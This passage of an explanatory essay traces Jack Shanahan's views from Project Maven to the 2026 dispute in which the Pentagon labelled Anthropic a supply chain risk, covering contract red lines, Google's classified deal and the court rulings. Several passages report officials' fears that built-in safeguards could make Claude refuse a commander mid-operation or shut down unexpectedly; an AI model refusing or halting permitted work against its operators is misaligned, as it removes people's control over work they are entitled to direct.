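Refusing military work had also become riskier for Google. In 2018, the company could withdraw and lose mainly revenue. By 2026, its competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing them. Manson adds that technology companies had gradually moved government work into separate units and hired veterans for them, so that employees who disliked it could work elsewhere. Manson also writes that years of pressure from Congress and the military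 over China had persuaded many executives that defence work was the patriotic choice.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried a different method from the petitioners of 2018. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he expected Google to tolerate losing 100 engineers but not a few stars. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots, and gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to him. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Turner does not think Dean used his influence against Google's own deal, though Turner could not have known everything Dean said in private.

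Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to him. Turner wrote in Transformer that he learned of the signed deal at 11:45 one night from a group on the messaging app Signal. Google never announced it internally. Turner resigned, and Dean had also left by early August, but Turner notes that no public information ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

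These events count against Shanahan's explanation. If secrecy turned Google's staff against Maven, the 2026 deal should have caused more trouble, because Google told its employees so little about it. The secrecy did anger some of them. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that it felt as if Google had done the deal "in the dark". But the same researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the contract, and some had not even heard of the letter against it. Shanahan concluded from Maven that both sides should explain themselves sooner. Google's managers seem to have concluded that they should tell their staff less, which worked in 2026.

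## What has he said since about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon?

When Google signed its classified deal in April 2026, Shanahan had been out of the military for almost six years. He was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and was still answering questions about Maven.

### Commercial technology first

In October 2020, a few months after he retired, Shanahan spoke to a Stanford class on technology and war. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who taught the class, published notes on the talk in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*. The notes paraphrase Shanahan's ideas, so the wording may not be his.

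Shanahan said the Maven team started with a problem, too much video, and went looking for a solution. The military's own laboratories were doing excellent research but had nothing ready to use. Advisers told the team to look at how much video YouTube, which Google owns, took in every day. Industry had already solved this kind of problem, so the Pentagon's task was to adapt commercial software quickly. He also wanted the Pentagon to release software that was good enough and let soldiers find the faults. For example, Maven's developers had trained their first algorithms without any footage of women in burkas, and found this out only when troops used the software in Afghanistan.

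He thought none of this could happen without a "disrupter", someone willing to break rules and annoy people. His own job had been to protect that person from above. In an interview the next year, he called the Marine colonel who ran Maven, evidently Drew Cukor, a "disrupter" too.

In Blank's notes, Shanahan recalled that Robert Work, who founded Maven, had said it was never meant to serve intelligence alone and had wanted to extend AI to every military mission. But in September 2021, on a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Shanahan said Maven was "all for the intelligence enterprise". Both can be true if the first describes Work's plans and the second describes the pilot. Many of Google's employees were worried about where the project would lead, and Work's plans were a better guide to that than the pilot.

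On the podcast, Shanahan said he would be proud of Maven for the rest of his life. He called Google's arrival "a stunning development that had some backlash". He described the company's engineers on the project as "absolutely world class" and said, "They were not the ones protesting, that was a different part of the company."

This fits what he had said in 2019 about engineers whose colleagues made them feel ostracised, but it oversimplifies the protest. Although Shanahan may be right about the people who wrote the code, the protesters also included engineers, such as Laura Nolan, a technical lead who resigned over Maven.

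He had also thought about how the Pentagon might attract such people. He said an appeal to patriotism "may or may not work" and money might not either, but good engineers like hard problems and the military has plenty. That might win over someone who finds defence work dull, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the work is wrong.

Start-ups had been easier to work with, and Shanahan said none of those Maven approached had been reluctant. Some needed cash before the end of the quarter and had been tempted by Chinese investment, but he said they turned it down once Maven got them under contract in time. He had warned the Senate about this problem in 2019. By 2021 he was proposing "a little bit more interventionist policies" to support the American AI industry as a whole.

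After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Shanahan returned to the mistrust between engineers and the Pentagon in a podcast with the venture capital firm Lux Capital. *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on rebuilding trust* lists Maven's longer-term implications, the ethics of military AI and the lessons of Ukraine among its subjects. The firm traces the mistrust to the Vietnam War, when protesters burned down university computing centres. Shanahan's own list of causes in 2019 started with Edward Snowden.

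His view of AI changed more than his view of Silicon Valley. In 2021 he took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, "off the table" and left it to researchers looking 50 to 100 years ahead. By 2025 he was endorsing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He was sceptical of that conclusion but said his doubt "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part", and he thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

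### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered military work willingly. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon that made it the first developer whose models the Pentagon could use in its most sensitive operations, according to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026). It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

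Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, the contract's wording barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through both the contract and safeguards in the models.

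In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* that the Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could give it broader authority to use Claude without the company's approval. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and he refused on 26 February.

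The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. He objected to a company having any say over "how we make operational decisions". *Anthropic and the DoW* quotes an argument made on the administration's behalf that elected leaders must control technology the military depends on, and that the department could not trust "a system a private company can switch off at any moment".

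After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, voiced his fear on a podcast, wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight (Fortune, 2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, traced Michael's anger back to December, when he asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to let its models stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Amodei's answer outraged him.

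This argument is serious because a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier in the middle of an attack, and terms such as "mass surveillance" leave room for dispute. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the principle "entirely defensible", but thought the department should apply it by not buying from companies that would not accept it. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that the department had agreed to Anthropic's terms in the original contract and was now trying to change them.

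The word "lawful" also settled less than Parnell implied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said Michael was on the phone suggesting that Anthropic allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans when Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. If so, the two sides disagreed about something the Pentagon might actually do, as well as about who should decide.

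### Why Shanahan sided with Anthropic

On 26 February, the day Amodei refused, Shanahan wrote on LinkedIn that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "More so than I was to Google's in 2018." He acknowledged that people could reasonably expect him to take the Pentagon's side, since he had been "square in the middle of Project Maven & Google".

Shanahan first vouched for Anthropic's motives, writing that the company was "committed to helping the government" and "not trying to play cute here." He said Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings.

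He then defended each of the red lines. *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026), a Business Insider article, quotes this part of the post at length. He wrote that nobody should consider putting any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He added that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons would not allow this, "at least in theory", without enough human oversight. He rejected surveillance with a brief "No thanks."

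His argument about weapons depends on the state of the technology. He ruled out any language model "in its current form", which leaves him free to change his mind about better ones. In 2019 he had expected future wars to be "algorithm against algorithm". Anthropic reasoned the same way when it said today's models were not reliable enough. Its reason for the other limit was that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights, an objection that better software would not remove.

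Shanahan went beyond Anthropic's two exceptions when he wrote that the leading models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and that over-reliance on them was "a recipe for catastrophe". Yet he had told Stanford students to release imperfect software and let the users find its faults. He was most likely more cautious here because mistakes could do more harm. An analyst could ignore an object that Maven's early software had mislabelled, but a fully autonomous weapon would have nobody to catch its mistakes.

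Shanahan did not really answer the Pentagon's main argument, that a company had no business imposing limits on an elected government. One could agree with that and still think both limits were sensible. He came closest to a reply when he proposed that government, industry and universities work out new rules together for "all frontier models, from all companies". That would take the decision away from any one supplier, but it would not have helped Hegseth and Amodei that week, since no such rules existed.

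He was also unhappy about how public the fight had become. "Painting a bullseye on Anthropic garners spicy headlines, but everyone loses in the end," he wrote. He thought the two sides should have settled it quietly, and that both had somehow misunderstood the terms of use in "the rush to roll out the models". In 2019, the lesson he drew from Maven was the need for transparency. The two positions are compatible if he wanted openness about a project's purpose and privacy during contract negotiations. But a private settlement might have left the public unaware that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about surveillance.

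On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shanahan responded that day on NBC's *Meet the Press Now*, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). He told The Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that Claude was the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military". Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, and he said it made no sense to pull it out just as troops were getting good at using it. This seems to conflict with his warning about over-reliance, though he could have wanted the military to keep Claude but trust it less.

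He was gloomier at a CNAS panel on 10 March. Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026) reports that he hoped for a renegotiation but thought the government's position was final. "We're going to regret this decision someday," he said. "It's short sighted." Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, called the designation "retribution" and said such designations were meant to keep technology from foreign companies, such as China's Huawei and ZTE, out of military systems. He pointed out that the United States had used Anthropic's tools to plan operations against Iran within a day of declaring the company a risk.

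### Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

In 2018 Google's employees objected to the contract, and their managers defended it until the protest made it too damaging to keep. At Anthropic, the chief executive objected. Some of his staff had earlier asked whether the military might use Claude in operations that killed people, and he had reassured them that the work was more mundane. When he refused Hegseth, employees publicly cheered him, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support. Unlike in 2018, the Pentagon was dealing with a company whose leaders and staff broadly agreed.

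The objections differed even more. The letter to Sundar Pichai said Google should not be in the business of war. Anthropic was already in that business and said it supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from its two exceptions, which to its knowledge had "not affected a single government mission to date". Shanahan had spent years trying to bring technology companies into defence work, so Anthropic's position was much easier for him to accept.

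Google also chose to leave, whereas the government expelled Anthropic, which wanted to stay on its existing terms. Eight years after officials complained that a leading AI company would not help them, their successors were removing one that was willing to. Even then, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took.

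In one respect, the Pentagon had more reason to worry about Anthropic than about Google. Google's limits took effect when its contract ended, and Maven could keep using the algorithms it already had. Anthropic had built some of its limits into the models, so a model could in principle refuse a commander's request in the middle of an operation. The department had also become unusually dependent on Anthropic. Michael later admitted that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute.

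Google's rivals also behaved differently from Anthropic's. Amazon and Microsoft took up Maven work after Google left, but neither had to accept terms that Google had refused. The 2026 dispute was entirely about terms. On the night of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said the same agreement gave the Pentagon "all lawful use", and that Anthropic had rejected this compromise. Lewin's account suggests that OpenAI's limits restated existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law permitted more.

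### How the dispute stands

Hegseth's post on 27 February had no clear legal force by itself. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which have disagreed.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in an opinion that Zvi's *AI #162* described as scathing. In August she struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

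The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. He cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Shanahan had also worried about Claude's reliability in war, but he feared that the military would trust it too much.

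On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, noting that since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

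Meanwhile the Pentagon has been moving classified work off Anthropic's models, a step Shanahan said made no sense. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, and that the Maven Smart System had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

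Both men had an interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that Shanahan overestimated how hard it would be to remove Claude. His prediction of regret is harder to judge because it was partly about losing one of the best American AI companies for future work, and a smooth change of software in 2026 does not show that this loss will do little harm.

Shanahan does not appear to have commented publicly on the court rulings or on the classified deal that Google signed a few weeks after the CNAS panel. He had thought it reasonable for Anthropic to forbid two uses, and Google's deal has much weaker wording on them.
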